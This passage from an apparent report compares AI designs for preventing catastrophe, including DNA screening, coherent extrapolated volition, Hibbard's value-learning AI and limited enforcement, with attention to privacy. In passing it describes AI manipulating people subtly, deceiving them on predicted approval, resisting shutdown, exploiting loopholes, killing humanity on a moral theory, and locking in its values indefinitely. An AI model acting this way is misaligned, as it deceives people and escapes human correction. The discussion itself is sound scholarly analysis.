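Kevin Macnish defends the access account with the example of a diary left behind in a café. When the owner comes back, a stranger has it but has not opened it. The owner lost control of the diary but will probably be relieved that nobody read it, which suggests that the owner's privacy is intact. Judith Jarvis Thomson gave a similar example in 1975. If a neighbour invents a device that sees through walls, you lose control over who can look at you at home, but she thought the neighbour doesn't violate your right to privacy until he points it at your house.

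These examples are persuasive partly because the danger is temporary. If the stranger kept the diary and promised never to open it, the owner's relief would not last. People might stop writing honestly, and the stranger would have power over them. A defender of the access account can call this a loss of security or freedom instead of privacy, but then much of the dispute is about which word to use. The harm is real either way, and a dominant AI could make it permanent.

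The access account is also less favourable to the AI than it first appears, because it depends on what counts as somebody. SecureDNA's database compares scrambled codes and understands nothing about the customer's research, so it would be odd to say that it has read the order. But an AI that can tell a novelist's murder plot from a real one must understand the diary about as well as a human reader would. If only a conscious reader can invade privacy, the answer depends on whether the AI is conscious, which may be impossible to establish. If understanding the diary and being able to act on it is enough, then both this AI and the God Machine have invaded everybody's privacy, even though they have told no one.

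The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum holds a third view, "contextual integrity", that information should flow in ways that suit the setting. Patients tell doctors things they would not tell an employer. On this view, screening DNA orders for pathogens may be appropriate because everyone involved knows that DNA can be dangerous, but very few people expect anyone to inspect their diary.

Structured transparency can satisfy the control account better than a promise of secrecy, because an AI that reads everything and merely chooses not to disclose it leaves customers with no control. Customers keep a good deal of control if they know exactly what the system will check their orders for, and if nobody can change that check without their representatives' consent.

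In 1984 US Supreme Court Justice William Brennan considered a version of this dispute. He imagined a device that could instantly detect whether a passer-by was carrying cocaine and would reveal nothing else. He thought it still raised questions about privacy, accuracy and whether the police would aim it at random or at people they had picked out. *Filtered Dragnets and the Anti-Authoritarian Fourth Amendment* (2024) takes up his example. It would allow such searches only if the authorities applied them evenhandedly, and would allow arrests only for conduct bad enough to deserve prison. A short list of very grave harms would easily meet the condition for arrests.

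A US judge rejected a similar search in August 2026. Investigators in Mississippi wanted phone records from six places, but only for phones that had connected to masts in at least two of them. Arnold & Porter's *Signal Lost* (2026) reports that Judge Carlton Reeves refused because the phone companies would have to search everybody's records to find the overlap. In his view, narrowing the results afterwards could not justify the search. He was not considering encrypted records, but his reasoning seems to apply to private set intersection, which also processes every record. His decision binds no other court, and other judges have allowed such requests.

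### How a narrow check grows

Cryptography can guarantee that screening reveals only matches, but not that every entry belongs on the list. Somebody could add a patented gene to SecureDNA's hazard list to block a competitor, and the system would enforce the patent as reliably as the ban on smallpox. The list is secret by design, even from the people who run the database, which keeps dangerous sequences from terrorists but also makes an improper entry harder to discover.

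Segal and his co-authors propose that any surveillance that touches innocent people's data should follow a public procedure, even when the details of an investigation stay secret. Authorities would also publish how often they used it. The public could then see a sudden rise in matches, but might not notice one new entry aimed at a small group.

Feigenbaum and Ford, in *Multiple Objectives of Lawful-Surveillance Protocols*, report the main objections to their own proposal. A compliant court could set the limit on matches so high that the agencies could decrypt everything. Officials might hear that cryptographers have made one kind of search safe and conclude that all mass surveillance is now harmless. Police who can search phone records while protecting privacy might also oppose new phone networks that create no such records. They consider these concerns reasonable, but answer that governments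 will search the records anyway and that it is better if they do so without reading them all.

A dominant AI makes it harder to prevent the screening from expanding. Apple's safeguard relied on two governments that did not control each other, and SecureDNA divides its key among separate servers. If one AI could overpower both governments or break into all the servers, these safeguards would restrain only the people who instruct the AI, and only as long as it obeyed the system's rules.

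### Weapons that are on no list

A list works best against known dangers. Știrile ProTV's *Parlamentul European a prelungit Chat Control până în 2028* cites analyses which found that software can identify known abuse images very accurately but can't yet recognise new ones reliably. Gammack warns of the same problem in biology, where AI can redesign a dangerous sequence so that it no longer resembles the original, or help somebody divide it into harmless-looking parts. SecureDNA tries to catch these by listing predicted variants and checking very short pieces, but its list can't include weapons that nobody has thought of.

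To catch new weapons, the system has to work out what a sequence would do, just as OpenAI's software has to work out what a user means. Computers can in principle make such judgements on encrypted data and reveal only a yes or no. Trask and his co-authors note that homomorphic encryption, one of the main techniques, needs heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks. A superintelligence might find a way to do it with much less. But a judgement is more likely to be wrong than an exact match, and an innocent person who wanted to appeal would have to let somebody see the data.

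Privacy also depends on what happens after a match. A DNA machine can refuse an order without knowing the customer's name, but the customer can then try another supplier. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030. If exactly 80% did, somebody who tried five suppliers at random would have about a 67% chance of finding one that didn't. Suppliers could stop this by sharing the names of refused customers, but most of those names would belong to honest researchers who had forgotten a certificate.

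An AI that controlled every DNA machine could refuse each prohibited request without needing to know who made it. It could not deal with a bank robber or a murderous former boyfriend this way. A phone number common to three robberies, for example, is useless until someone finds out whose it is.

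## Coherent extrapolated volition and what it must know about people

A screening system can learn very little about people because its makers decide in advance what it will look for. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) sets no such limit, because the AI would have to find out what people want, and almost anything about a person could be relevant to that.

Yudkowsky set out the proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), three years after he described the Sysop. The AI would act on what people would want if they were better informed, where those wishes agreed, instead of obeying requests or enforcing a list of rules.

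### The box with the diamond

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A but his volition is box B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating a person's volition means working out what they would choose after corrections of this kind.

Most wishes are harder to correct. Suppose Anna wants the council to remove a phone mast near her house because she thinks it gives her daughter headaches, but the real cause is carbon monoxide leaking from the family's boiler. If Anna knew this, she would want the boiler repaired and would stop caring about the mast. Her neighbour Ben also wants the mast removed, but only because it spoils his view, so learning about the boiler would not change his mind. If Anna and Ben signed the same petition, the AI has to know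 why each of them signed to predict which of them would change their mind.

The AI would imagine people knowing more and also thinking faster, which includes thinking for longer or with more brainpower. A man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes might find a simpler way after thinking for another week.

The AI would also imagine people as they would like to be. Fred might want to murder Steve out of hatred, but claim he wants to do it because Steve hurts people. If Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and would be horrified at himself once his hatred faded, the AI would not count the murder as part of his volition. Finally, it would imagine people growing up together for longer, because they change their minds partly by talking to one another.

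These changes could take people a long way from their present views, and Yudkowsky calls how far they go "distance". Anna would accept the correction about her boiler as soon as someone showed her the leak, so the distance is short. At a medium distance, she would need a long education before she agreed. At a long distance, her present self could not understand the result.

### Why CEV does not fix today's morality

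In a later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky imagines the ancient Greeks building a superintelligence and programming it with their own values. It might have pursued glorious deaths in battle for ever. He thinks people today could make a similar mistake. His 2004 paper suggests that later generations might find keeping chimpanzees in cages, or sending children to school, as shocking as slavery is now. Under CEV, the AI could oppose such a practice if it predicted that people would come to condemn the practice, even if its programmers saw nothing wrong with it.

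The AI could also replace CEV itself. Yudkowsky meant it as a starting point, from which people's extrapolated wishes could choose a different arrangement.

People alive now might dislike the result. He pointed out that even most American abolitionists of 1800 would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and might have doubted abolition if they had known it would lead there. He was therefore wary of letting the programmers inspect the predicted future and adjust it. One compromise was a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the outcome and could only approve or reject it.

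### What happens when wishes conflict

People's extrapolated wishes cohere when many people strongly agree and few strongly object. Spread and muddle make agreement harder to find. Spread is uncertainty about what a person would want, perhaps because the answer depends on choices she has not yet made. Muddle is contradiction within one person's wishes, as when a man would reject a banana if you gave him one and complain if you didn't.

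Coherence depends on how strong and clear a preference is, as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI also doesn't have to settle every disagreement. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want to avoid being turned into paperclips by a badly designed AI, so the AI should prevent that. It should take no action on pizza toppings, which people might never agree about.

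Yudkowsky wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, he wanted the AI to shut down safely instead of guessing.

### What the AI must know about each person

To correct Anna's mistake, the AI needs to know the reasons behind her wish. To predict what she would think after a year's reflection, it needs to know how she reasons and which arguments would persuade her. It also has to know what she dislikes about herself, which she may never have told anyone. To predict how people would develop together, it needs to know who influences whom. If it did all this for every individual, it would need information roughly as private as anything the God Machine reads.

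In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky doesn't say whether the AI would get this information by scanning brains, reading messages or asking questions. He writes that its knowledge of a person might include "a complete readout of your brain-state" or an approximate model of the person's mind. In the case of Fred and Steve, he simply imagines looking inside Fred's mind. When a reader asked how extrapolation would work, he said he was thinking of a detailed model of each individual, but thought very rough modelling from a tiny amount of information might correctly predict some things.

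The AI can model Anna only up to a certain level of detail, because a sufficiently accurate model might be conscious. The AI would then have created a person in order to question her. Yudkowsky accepts that forbidding conscious models could make predictions about individuals less accurate, though predictions about the whole population might still be good enough.

He also says the AI should stop if it predicts that people would not want a soulless machine to predict them. However, it would have to model them to find this out, as if the police searched a house to find out whether the owner would have agreed to it. The AI could begin with a crude model and use it only to ask about consent. Even then, Anna's refusal today would not settle the matter, because the AI might predict that a better-informed Anna would agree.

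### Hibbard's model of every person

Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains in much more detail how an AI could learn everyone's values. His design uses people's present values and, unlike CEV, does not try to make them wiser. But it also has to predict what each person would think of futures they have never considered.

Everyone would have an AI companion to talk to. A separate learning system would observe these conversations, along with people's dealings with one another and with their surroundings, and build a model of society that included each individual. The learning system could not act. A second AI would use its model to decide what to do. For each possible future, the second AI would let the model of Anna explore that future and give it a score from 0 to 1. It would do the same with everyone else's model, using the parents' models for young children. The value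 of a future with *n* people would be

*U* = (*f*(*u*₁) + *f*(*u*₂) + … + *f*(*u*ₙ)) / *n*

where *u*₁ is the first person's score, and so on. The function *f* gives more weight to improvements for people with low scores. If *f* were the square root, for example, raising one person's score from 0.1 to 0.2 would add about 0.13 to the sum, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 would add only about 0.05.

Hibbard doesn't want to rely on asking people to score possible futures, because there would be far too many. He also doubts that people can describe their own values. He cites experiments in which men said which of two photographs of women they preferred. Researchers sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected, and many of the men explained why they had chosen it.

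He calls the design "extremely intrusive" because the AI must know everyone well enough to predict how they would value any conceivable outcome. It would have to keep observing people, since their values change. He says the AI would also be manipulative, and that if people disliked obvious manipulation, it would manipulate them subtly. He accepts all this because he thinks powerful AI will probably be intrusive anyway, and he would rather it served everyone's values than a company's profits.

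Hibbard suggests that people could consent to the modelling in return for having their values count. He also considers two levels of opting out.

| Choice | Talks to an AI companion | Observed by the learning system | Values count |
|---|---|---|---|
| No opt-out | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Level 1 | No | Yes | Yes, perhaps less accurately |
| Level 2 | No | Only incidentally | No |

Level 1 gives people little privacy. Level 2 gives them more, but they would have no direct influence on the AI and would have to rely on other people's compassion. Their privacy would still be limited, because the system could hear them when they spoke to somebody it was observing. If 99% of people had not opted out, it could hear almost all of their conversations.

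This leaves out the option of having a say without being watched. Voters in a secret ballot don't have to let anyone study their lives first. An AI could let people who opted out describe their values in writing. These descriptions would be less accurate than a detailed model, but many people might prefer writing one to having no influence.

Hibbard also discusses giving each person or group a private AI, but this might not reduce surveillance. An AI that served only a few people could serve them better by knowing more about everyone else, so it would have a reason to monitor outsiders unless its owners cared about other people's privacy. Private AIs might also compete in ways that endanger people.

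### Samples, psychology and interviews

CEV might need much less information if the AI extrapolated the wishes of a population instead of those of every individual. Yudkowsky imagines the AI being 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would agree with some proposition. A random sample can provide an estimate like that. If the AI could extrapolate each sampled person perfectly, it would need to examine only about 2,700 people, or roughly one in every 3 million.

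But the sample would almost certainly include nobody from a community of 1,000 people in a remote valley. The AI would need to sample about 24 million people worldwide to have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Leaving them out would hardly affect a decision about preventing pandemics, but it would matter a great deal to a decision about flooding their valley. The AI could sample small communities more heavily, but it would first need to know who belonged to them.

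A sample would represent everyone roughly as a jury does. Everyone would have the same chance of being selected, but the calculation would leave out most people's own reasons. Yudkowsky said he would enjoy knowing that the extrapolation had taken his individual choices into account, though he guessed that CEV could work without this.

An AI that relied on general psychology would need even less information about individuals. It could infer that Anna wants to avoid pain and protect her daughter, because nearly all parents do, but not why she and Ben signed the petition. It might also mistake the values of students at Western universities for everyone's, because much psychological research has studied them. The AI would be extrapolating a typical human. Yudkowsky mentions an "idealized generic human" as something to try if CEV turned out badly, so he treats it as a different proposal.

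Voluntary interviews would give people more control. Anna could tell the AI about the headaches, and the AI could tell her about the boiler and ask again, so it wouldn't have to predict her answer. The photograph experiments suggest that some of people's explanations would be wrong. A superintelligence could also steer people by choosing which facts to tell them. Yudkowsky thought that even having CEV argue with people would harm them, because they should develop their own philosophies.

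People who volunteered for interviews would also differ from those who refused. Suppose that 30% of people care strongly about privacy, and that half of them agree to an interview, compared with 90% of everyone else. Only about 19% of the interviewees would then care strongly about privacy, so the AI would underestimate how many people objected to its methods. It could correct for this if it knew how the two groups differed, but it would know least about the people who refused.

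How much information the AI needs depends on what it will do. Yudkowsky guessed that people would want CEV to provide only "emergency first aid" and leave them to decide their own futures. General psychology and a few thousand interviews could probably establish that people don't want to die in a pandemic, but that evidence would be a poor basis for deciding how everyone should raise children or divide property.

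### Learning values is different from policing conduct

An AI could learn from a sample of people that nearly everyone wants to prevent pandemics, but even a perfect model of humanity's values would not show whether a particular laboratory was growing a deadly virus. To stop an attack, the AI would need current information about people, materials or machines. A DNA screening system, for example, can block a dangerous order without any information about the customer's values.

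A CEV-based AI could therefore study people's values in depth and do very little policing. But its programmers could not promise that it would police so little, because CEV leaves the choice of policies to people's extrapolated wishes. If people's extrapolated wishes included making everyone wear Bostrom's freedom tag, the AI could require it.

The two tasks also allow different protections. Police eventually have to identify the person planning an attack, but an AI learning values often needs only a total or an average, so it could delete names or do the calculation on encrypted scores. In Hibbard's design, however, the learning system passes its whole model of society to the AI that acts. A model that predicts how Anna would score a future might also predict whether she would join a banned protest. Separating the two systems keeps the learning system from acting, but it doesn't stop the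 acting AI from using what the learning system has learned about individuals.

A more private version would keep the individual models sealed. The acting AI would submit a possible future and receive only the average score. This would protect Anna as long as the AI could not open the models, but that would be hard to guarantee if no one could overpower the AI.

### Whether extrapolated wishes would agree

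People might still disagree after learning every relevant fact and considering every argument. Yudkowsky had two main reasons to hope for more agreement. Many disputes rest on factual mistakes, which the extrapolation would remove. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out because enemies want opposite things, whereas the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi, reinforce each other.

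This works only if the hatreds are roughly balanced. If a billion people hate a community of 10,000, their wishes add up too. He acknowledged a similar danger, that 80% of humanity might turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation and might vote to exclude the other 20% from future decisions.

Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, replies that people don't have to agree about everything. If two people each want an apple, they may fight over one but not over two. An AI that made resources plentiful could therefore satisfy people with very different aims. This is a good answer to disputes over food, land or money, but a much weaker one when people care about how others live. If one man wants to practise his religion and his neighbour wants nobody anywhere to practise it, giving them more resources won't help.

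### How the procedure changes the result

Even if the AI knew everyone's extrapolated wishes exactly, somebody would have to decide whose wishes to include and how to combine them. A commenter on Arbital lists several options, such as weighting every living person equally, including everyone who has ever lived, or weighting people by their present influence, and doubts that any of them is the obvious choice. Arbital defends starting with everyone now alive because it is a simple rule that people could agree on, and because their extrapolated wishes could still protect animals or include the dead. These are good practical reasons, but different starting rules could produce different futures, as the 2004 paper acknowledges.

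Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* gives examples of how much the method of combining preferences can matter. One method rescales each person's preferences to have the same variance, a measure of how widely they differ from their average, and then adds them up. Suppose Bob wants one exact outcome and thinks all the others are equally bad. With *N* possible outcomes, rescaling puts his favourite about √*N* units above the rest. For someone whose preferences are spread evenly, the best outcome is only about 3.5 units above the worst. With more than about 8 × 10^20 possible outcomes, Bob could outvote 8 billion such people who all thought his favourite was the worst. A superintelligence could probably arrange the world in far more ways than that.

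Another method has representatives bargain on everyone's behalf. If they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person gets their way. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everybody else, and an ordinary person values the best future at 1, an empty future at 0, and the hell at −100. Failure to agree is then worth at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to an ordinary person. Ordinary people would be better off giving the 1% almost everything than risking the random draw. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted this objection and said that ordinary humans probably shouldn't try to implement CEV anyway.

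Removing the random draw would take away the tiny group's advantage, but it could let a majority harm minorities. Cederborg considers a united 51% who would mildly prefer the AI to hurt the other 49%. Under a rule that always picks the option that beats every other in a two-way vote, the 51% would get what they wanted. In ordinary politics, such a majority might hold back for fear of civil war, but nobody could fight a dominant AI.

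### What other people want done to Dave

Cederborg attributes all these failures to individuals having almost no influence over the AI's aims for them. In his example, a man called Dave cracks his knuckles and wants to remain someone who enjoys it. Everyone else wants the AI to change him. They all feel equally strongly, and nobody has any view about personal autonomy. An AI that follows the group's will must change Dave, but one that gives him meaningful influence over its aims for him must leave him alone. Cederborg concludes that an AI cannot follow the group's will and also guarantee each person this influence, which he considers necessary for safety.

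Real people do have views about autonomy. If most of them would want others left alone, CEV would protect Dave. Yudkowsky guessed that extrapolated humanity would adopt a bill of rights. But Dave's protection would still depend on other people's values, as it would if he had chosen Hibbard's second level of opting out. Simply averaging everyone's scores would protect him very little. If changing Dave raised everyone else's score by a billionth, their scores would rise by about 8 in total, while his could fall by no more than 1.

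Yudkowsky had already discussed a similar complaint from a reader who did not want CEV to coerce individuals. He replied that programmers who wrote a list of rights into the system would impose their own opinions on humanity, and would get some of the rights wrong. He also argued that a collective system could later give individuals control over their own lives, but a system that began with individual control could never change its basic rules. This is a serious reason for caution, but the collective system could also make irreversible mistakes. If a majority had the AI change Dave so thoroughly that he no longer wanted his old self back, a later bill of rights would not restore him.

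A commenter on Cederborg's post thinks developers are unlikely to pursue goals like CEV, because an AI that follows instructions is easier to build and more useful to them. Cederborg answers that people might use such an AI to build a CEV-based one later. Arbital recommends building a more limited AI before attempting CEV. The commenter may be right about what developers will do, but that prediction doesn't address Cederborg's objection to CEV itself.

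If Dave could veto changes to himself, the AI would also need to know less about him. It could ask whether he wanted to change and accept his answer without finding out why he cracks his knuckles. But it would also have to respect mistaken refusals, including Anna's if she turned away the engineer who had come to repair her boiler.

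## Limited enforcement compared with coherent extrapolated volition

A limited enforcement design enforces rules that people already accept, whereas coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) looks for rules they would accept after reflection. If Dave could veto changes to himself, the AI would have to accept what he says now, even if it predicted that a wiser Dave would say something else. Limited enforcement treats everyone this way. The two approaches can produce very different results, even for a hundred people on an imaginary island.

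### A hundred islanders and four bans

The island has 45 farmers, 35 fishers and 20 members of a sect. The farmers and fishers share a religion, which the sect openly mocks. Everyone wants the AI to ban engineered pandemics. The farmers and fishers also want it to ban invasion and blasphemy. The sect opposes both bans. Its members hope a neighbouring country will one day send soldiers to free them, and they want to keep saying what they think. Only the sect, whose members eat no meat, wants to ban factory farming.

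| Ban | Supporters now | Passes if all must agree | Passes at 80% | Under CEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | 100 | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly stays |
| Invasion | 80 | No | Yes | Probably stays |
| Blasphemy | 80 | No | Yes | May go |
| Factory farming | 20 | No | No | May come in |

The outcome under CEV depends on each group's reasons. Suppose the fishers want to ban blasphemy because they believe it causes storms. If they knew more about the weather, they would no longer believe this, and support would fall from 80 to 45. The farmers find blasphemy insulting, so learning about storms would not change their minds, but growing up alongside the sect might.

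Reflection could also raise support for the ban on factory farming. If all the fishers and 30 of the farmers changed their minds after learning how the pigs live, 85 people would support it. But perhaps the sect objects to factory farming only because it believes pigs are reincarnated ancestors. If that is false, and nobody else changes their mind, better information would leave the ban with no supporters.

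Requiring unanimity protects the sect, but it wouldn't work for the whole world. If more than one person in a million would destroy civilisation given the chance, as Bostrom thinks plausible, over 8,000 people would presumably vote against the ban on pandemics. The enforcer therefore needs a lower threshold, but even a 99% threshold would let the majority impose a rule on 80 million people who object to it.

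No threshold of support can separate the ban on invasion from the ban on blasphemy, because the same 80 people support both and the same 20 oppose both. To accept one ban and reject the other, the islanders would need to restrict what the AI may enforce, for instance by allowing it to prevent only violence. That restriction is itself a moral judgement, and the sect might argue that violence against pigs should count.

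Large majorities do support rules that target minorities. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, cite a finding that consensual sex between people of the same sex is still a crime in 67 countries. By their count, well over two billion adults live in countries where most people reject homosexuality. That is too few to reach 80% in a worldwide vote, but if a treaty let each country write its own list, an AI could enforce such views indefinitely.

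### Five differences

| | Limited enforcement | CEV |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI decides | How to prevent the acts on a fixed list | Anything on which people's extrapolated wishes agree |
| Whose consent counts | People or governments as they are now | Everyone alive at the start, as the AI predicts they would be if wiser |
| How errors come to light and change | People complain, then amend the list by vote or treaty | The AI revises its predictions |
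| What becomes hard to change | The list and the procedure for amending it | The method of extrapolation, unless the extrapolated wishes replace it |
| What the AI must know about individuals | Enough to detect the acts on the list | People's values and reasons, plus whatever its chosen policies require |

The last row depends heavily on which rules the AI enforces. Satellites can detect an invasion, and inspectors can find a shed containing thousands of pigs without learning about the farmer's private life. A ban on pandemics may require checks on laboratories and DNA orders. To enforce the ban on blasphemy, the AI would have to listen to what the islanders say at home, so the 80% rule's list requires very intrusive surveillance even though it is short.

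Coherent extrapolated volition might replace the blasphemy ban with the ban on factory farming, which would be much better for the islanders' privacy. But the AI would first have to find out why the fishers fear blasphemy and what the farmers would think of pigs if they didn't earn a living from raising them.

Consent also means something different in each design. Under limited enforcement, a sect member who votes against a rule can tell her neighbours how she voted and check whether the count includes her. Under CEV, neither her vote nor Anna's refusal to be modelled would settle the matter.

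### Whether a few prohibitions could be enough

The case for limited enforcement is that an AI may be able to keep people safe without understanding everything they value. David Dalrymple, one of the two people whose earlier version of the night watchman Neyman later learned about, gave this idea a precise form in December 2022. Writing as davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, he called it the "deontic sufficiency hypothesis". ("Deontic" means concerned with duties and prohibitions.)

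The hypothesis is that people can identify a set of features of the future, each scored at zero or less, such that it is feasible to keep every score close to zero and doing so will very probably save humanity from extinction and similar disasters. One feature might be minus the number of people killed by engineered viruses, so a future with a thousand such deaths would score −1,000 on it. Dalrymple has compared this to protecting somebody's hearing, which you can do by keeping the sound below 80 decibels even if you understand nothing about music.

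He hopes to define many of the harms in terms of boundaries, such as the one around a person's body. A virus crosses that boundary from outside but a tumour doesn't, so an AI that only guarded boundaries would stop pandemics but wouldn't cure cancer.

Dalrymple expects the right set of prohibitions to demand more than "don't kill everyone" but less than everything CEV would endorse. If so, CEV would never need to repeal them. The ban on pandemics probably meets this condition, but the ban on blasphemy doesn't if the islanders would abandon it on reflection. Nobody can be sure which rules qualify without doing the extrapolation, so whoever writes the list would have to choose rules that look right on almost any moral view.

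To apply the prohibitions, people and AI tools would build a family of mathematical models of the world, broad enough to cover what is uncertain about it. A planning system would then look for a course of action, and separate software would have to prove that this course of action kept the scores within agreed limits in every model. Dalrymple thinks that if any of his assumptions is wrong, the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe", because the developers would find out before they switched the AI on.

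A commenter on the post said that finding such a plan is "essentially the task of building and aligning an AGI" (artificial general intelligence, which can do anything a person can). Another called the proposal far too ambitious and wanted to start with much simpler simulated worlds, and Dalrymple agreed with starting there. In 2024 he said that his later research programme, Safeguarded AI, had made the draft largely outdated.

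The hypothesis is about survival and doesn't limit surveillance. A plan that put a camera in every bedroom could score zero on every feature unless one of them was the number of cameras.

### Prohibitions on the AI itself

In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) argues that developers should give AIs some prohibitions that no amount of good can outweigh. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that people would really want an AI to kill millions of innocents, and a one-in-a-hundred chance that its goals are faulty in a way that makes it want to. If the AI does want to kill them, faulty goals are 10,000 times more likely to be the explanation. An absolute ban would therefore almost always be the right choice.

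Such prohibitions could also help people correct the AI. It might prefer to keep running but have an absolute duty not to stop anyone from switching it off. For a dominant AI, this duty would have to distinguish an authorised shutdown from sabotage, because otherwise anyone plotting harm could switch the AI off and leave people unprotected. Barrington also warns that the AI will look for loopholes. For example, an AI forbidden to kill might make people so miserable that they kill themselves.

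These duties apply only to the AI's own actions. An AI can obey a duty never to release a virus without knowing anything about a stranger's laboratory, but it would need to know about that laboratory to prevent every release. Barrington's argument therefore supports limits on an enforcer's means, such as never killing a suspect or never entering a home without permission, better than it supports any list of acts to prevent.

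Kazeev and Phan propose a similar foundation for AI systems in general. They would stop training AI on people's average preferences and set minimum standards that no preference can override. The AI would try to solve the user's problem competently, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. Within those standards, it could adapt to different cultures and leave people to settle questions such as how to balance economic growth against conservation.

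One argument for enforcing a floor of accepted moral policies instead of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is that developers can already check an AI's claims against the facts, but nobody can check a claim about what humanity would want. A CEV-based AI might also deceive people if it concluded that their wiser selves would approve. The floor forbids such deception. Honesty is even more important in a dominant AI, because people can't correct an enforcer that lies about what it has been doing.

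Lawfulness is less helpful. Kazeev and Phan use the term to mean that rules apply predictably and to everyone alike, and they treat unjust laws as a separate problem. An AI could enforce the islanders' ban on blasphemy predictably, with the same penalty for everyone. Their floor would improve the enforcer's conduct, but it doesn't determine which rules belong on the list.

### Dangers in the rules themselves

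An AI can follow respectable moral rules and still be dangerous, as D'Alessandro argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*. Many philosophers hold that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. An AI that strictly applied this cautious-sounding principle might decide that having children is wrong, because anyone born will feel both pain and pleasure, and in an ordinary life the pleasure may not be much greater than the pain.

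The AI might then expect people to use it to settle space, which could bring 10^23 new people into existence. If it aimed to commit as few wrongs as possible over its whole future, it might kill or disable the roughly 10^10 people who could use it this way, because by its own count each wrong it committed would avoid 10 trillion others.

This danger arises mainly for an AI that uses a general moral theory to judge nearly everything it does. An AI whose only rule is a ban on releasing engineered viruses has no principle from which to derive a ban on children. AIs may also be less literal-minded than the example suggests. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) note in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that current language models have a good deal of common sense. A cleaning robot built on one and told to behave like a human janitor would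 know that a sweet wrapper is more likely to be rubbish than a phone is. D'Alessandro doubts, however, that people can rely on an AI to let common sense override its principles. An AI could understand that people would be horrified by an action and still take it.

His other objection does apply to short lists. Almost every act has some chance of causing serious harm, so an AI that tolerated no risk could do almost nothing. If it tolerates small risks, somebody has to set the limit. Suppose it allows any laboratory whose chance of starting a pandemic is at most one in a million each year. If 100,000 laboratories are at that limit, the chance that at least one starts a pandemic is nearly 10% a year. A simple limit also gives the AI no reason to prefer one forbidden act to another, even if one would kill a thousand people and the other would kill everyone.

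Barrington's partial solution is for the AI to multiply the probability of a harm by its seriousness and round the result. Suppose it counts each death as 1 and rounds to the nearest thousandth. A one-in-10,000 chance of killing one person comes to 0.0001, which rounds to zero, so an ordinary benefit can justify the risk. The same chance of killing a billion people comes to 100,000, which no benefit can justify. The AI would also choose a thousand deaths over human extinction. To stop small risks from adding up, it could round more finely after each risk it takes.

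An enforcer that used this method on laboratories would have to keep a running total of everybody's risks, so it would need more information than if it judged each laboratory separately. D'Alessandro cites Barrington's work on the problem but says that no theory of absolute prohibitions is widely accepted yet.

Even so, D’Alessandro thinks that safety should take priority over morality when the two conflict and a catastrophe is possible. One of his reasons is that people can usually reverse a safety measure but cannot reverse extinction. This favours an AI that enforces a short list of prohibitions over one that acts on a complete theory of what is good, as long as people can reverse the prohibitions.

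### How an AI could preserve a code

Human institutions change partly because each generation has to teach the institution's rules to the next, and partly because officials have their own aims. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AGI could remove both causes. An institution staffed by AIs could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

If the islanders told their AI to enforce the ban on blasphemy for ever, it would begin by storing the text in many places and comparing the copies. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of an error in a particular letter, the chance that at least two are wrong is about three in a trillion.

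The text alone won't settle new cases, such as a joke in a language that doesn't exist yet. The AI would therefore also store a copy of its original self. Thousands of years later, the institution could start up several of these copies, explain the joke to each in a different way, let them discuss it and take a majority vote. The institution could also regularly reset the AIs that do routine work to a state it had already tested. Voting removes random errors but not mistakes that all the copies share. A very cautious institution might also keep its AIs away from any argument that could change their values, or even stop progress in philosophy.

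The institution would still have to defend itself. If it began with overwhelming power, it could build loyal AIs that far outnumbered everyone else. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that it might then need only enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or leaving to settle empty parts of space. These claims are about what would be possible and don't predict that anyone will do it.

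That amount of surveillance might keep the institution in power, but enforcing its code could require much more. To enforce the ban on blasphemy, it would have to listen to people for as long as the ban lasted. If it tried to stop progress in philosophy among people as well as AIs, it would also have to monitor what people read and discuss.

The same methods could preserve good rules. The examples in *AGI and Lock-in* include a ban on weapons of mass destruction and a requirement to make decisions democratically. Some kinds of stability may be essential for liberal democracy to survive for very long. The difficulty is choosing which rules later generations may change, and how.

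### Changing the rules by vote or by prediction

An institution can be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people. Neyman's night watchman would work like this, since the major powers could change its duties if they all agreed.

The vote needed to repeal a rule matters as much as the vote needed to adopt it. Suppose that after some years only 35 of the 100 islanders still support the ban on blasphemy. If repeal requires 80 votes, the ban survives even though the other 65 want to end it. If every ban instead expires after 20 years unless 80 people vote to renew it, any 21 people can end it. The ban on pandemics would probably survive, but an important rule could lapse because of an unrelated quarrel.

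Under CEV, the AI could drop the ban on blasphemy as soon as it predicted that better-informed islanders would reject it, without anyone having to campaign for years first. Extrapolation might also help those who can't vote or sign a treaty, such as pigs. Under limited enforcement, a ban on factory farming has little chance as long as 80 islanders want cheap meat.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes a related argument in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* for eventually giving most important decisions to AIs that study moral questions and change their values as they learn. Like Yudkowsky, Bentham's Bulldog suspects that our society is making serious moral mistakes, and thinks most people would ignore a superintelligent AI that told them wild animal suffering was very important. This is a serious problem for votes and treaties, because the people who benefit from a wrong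 may be the only ones who can end it.
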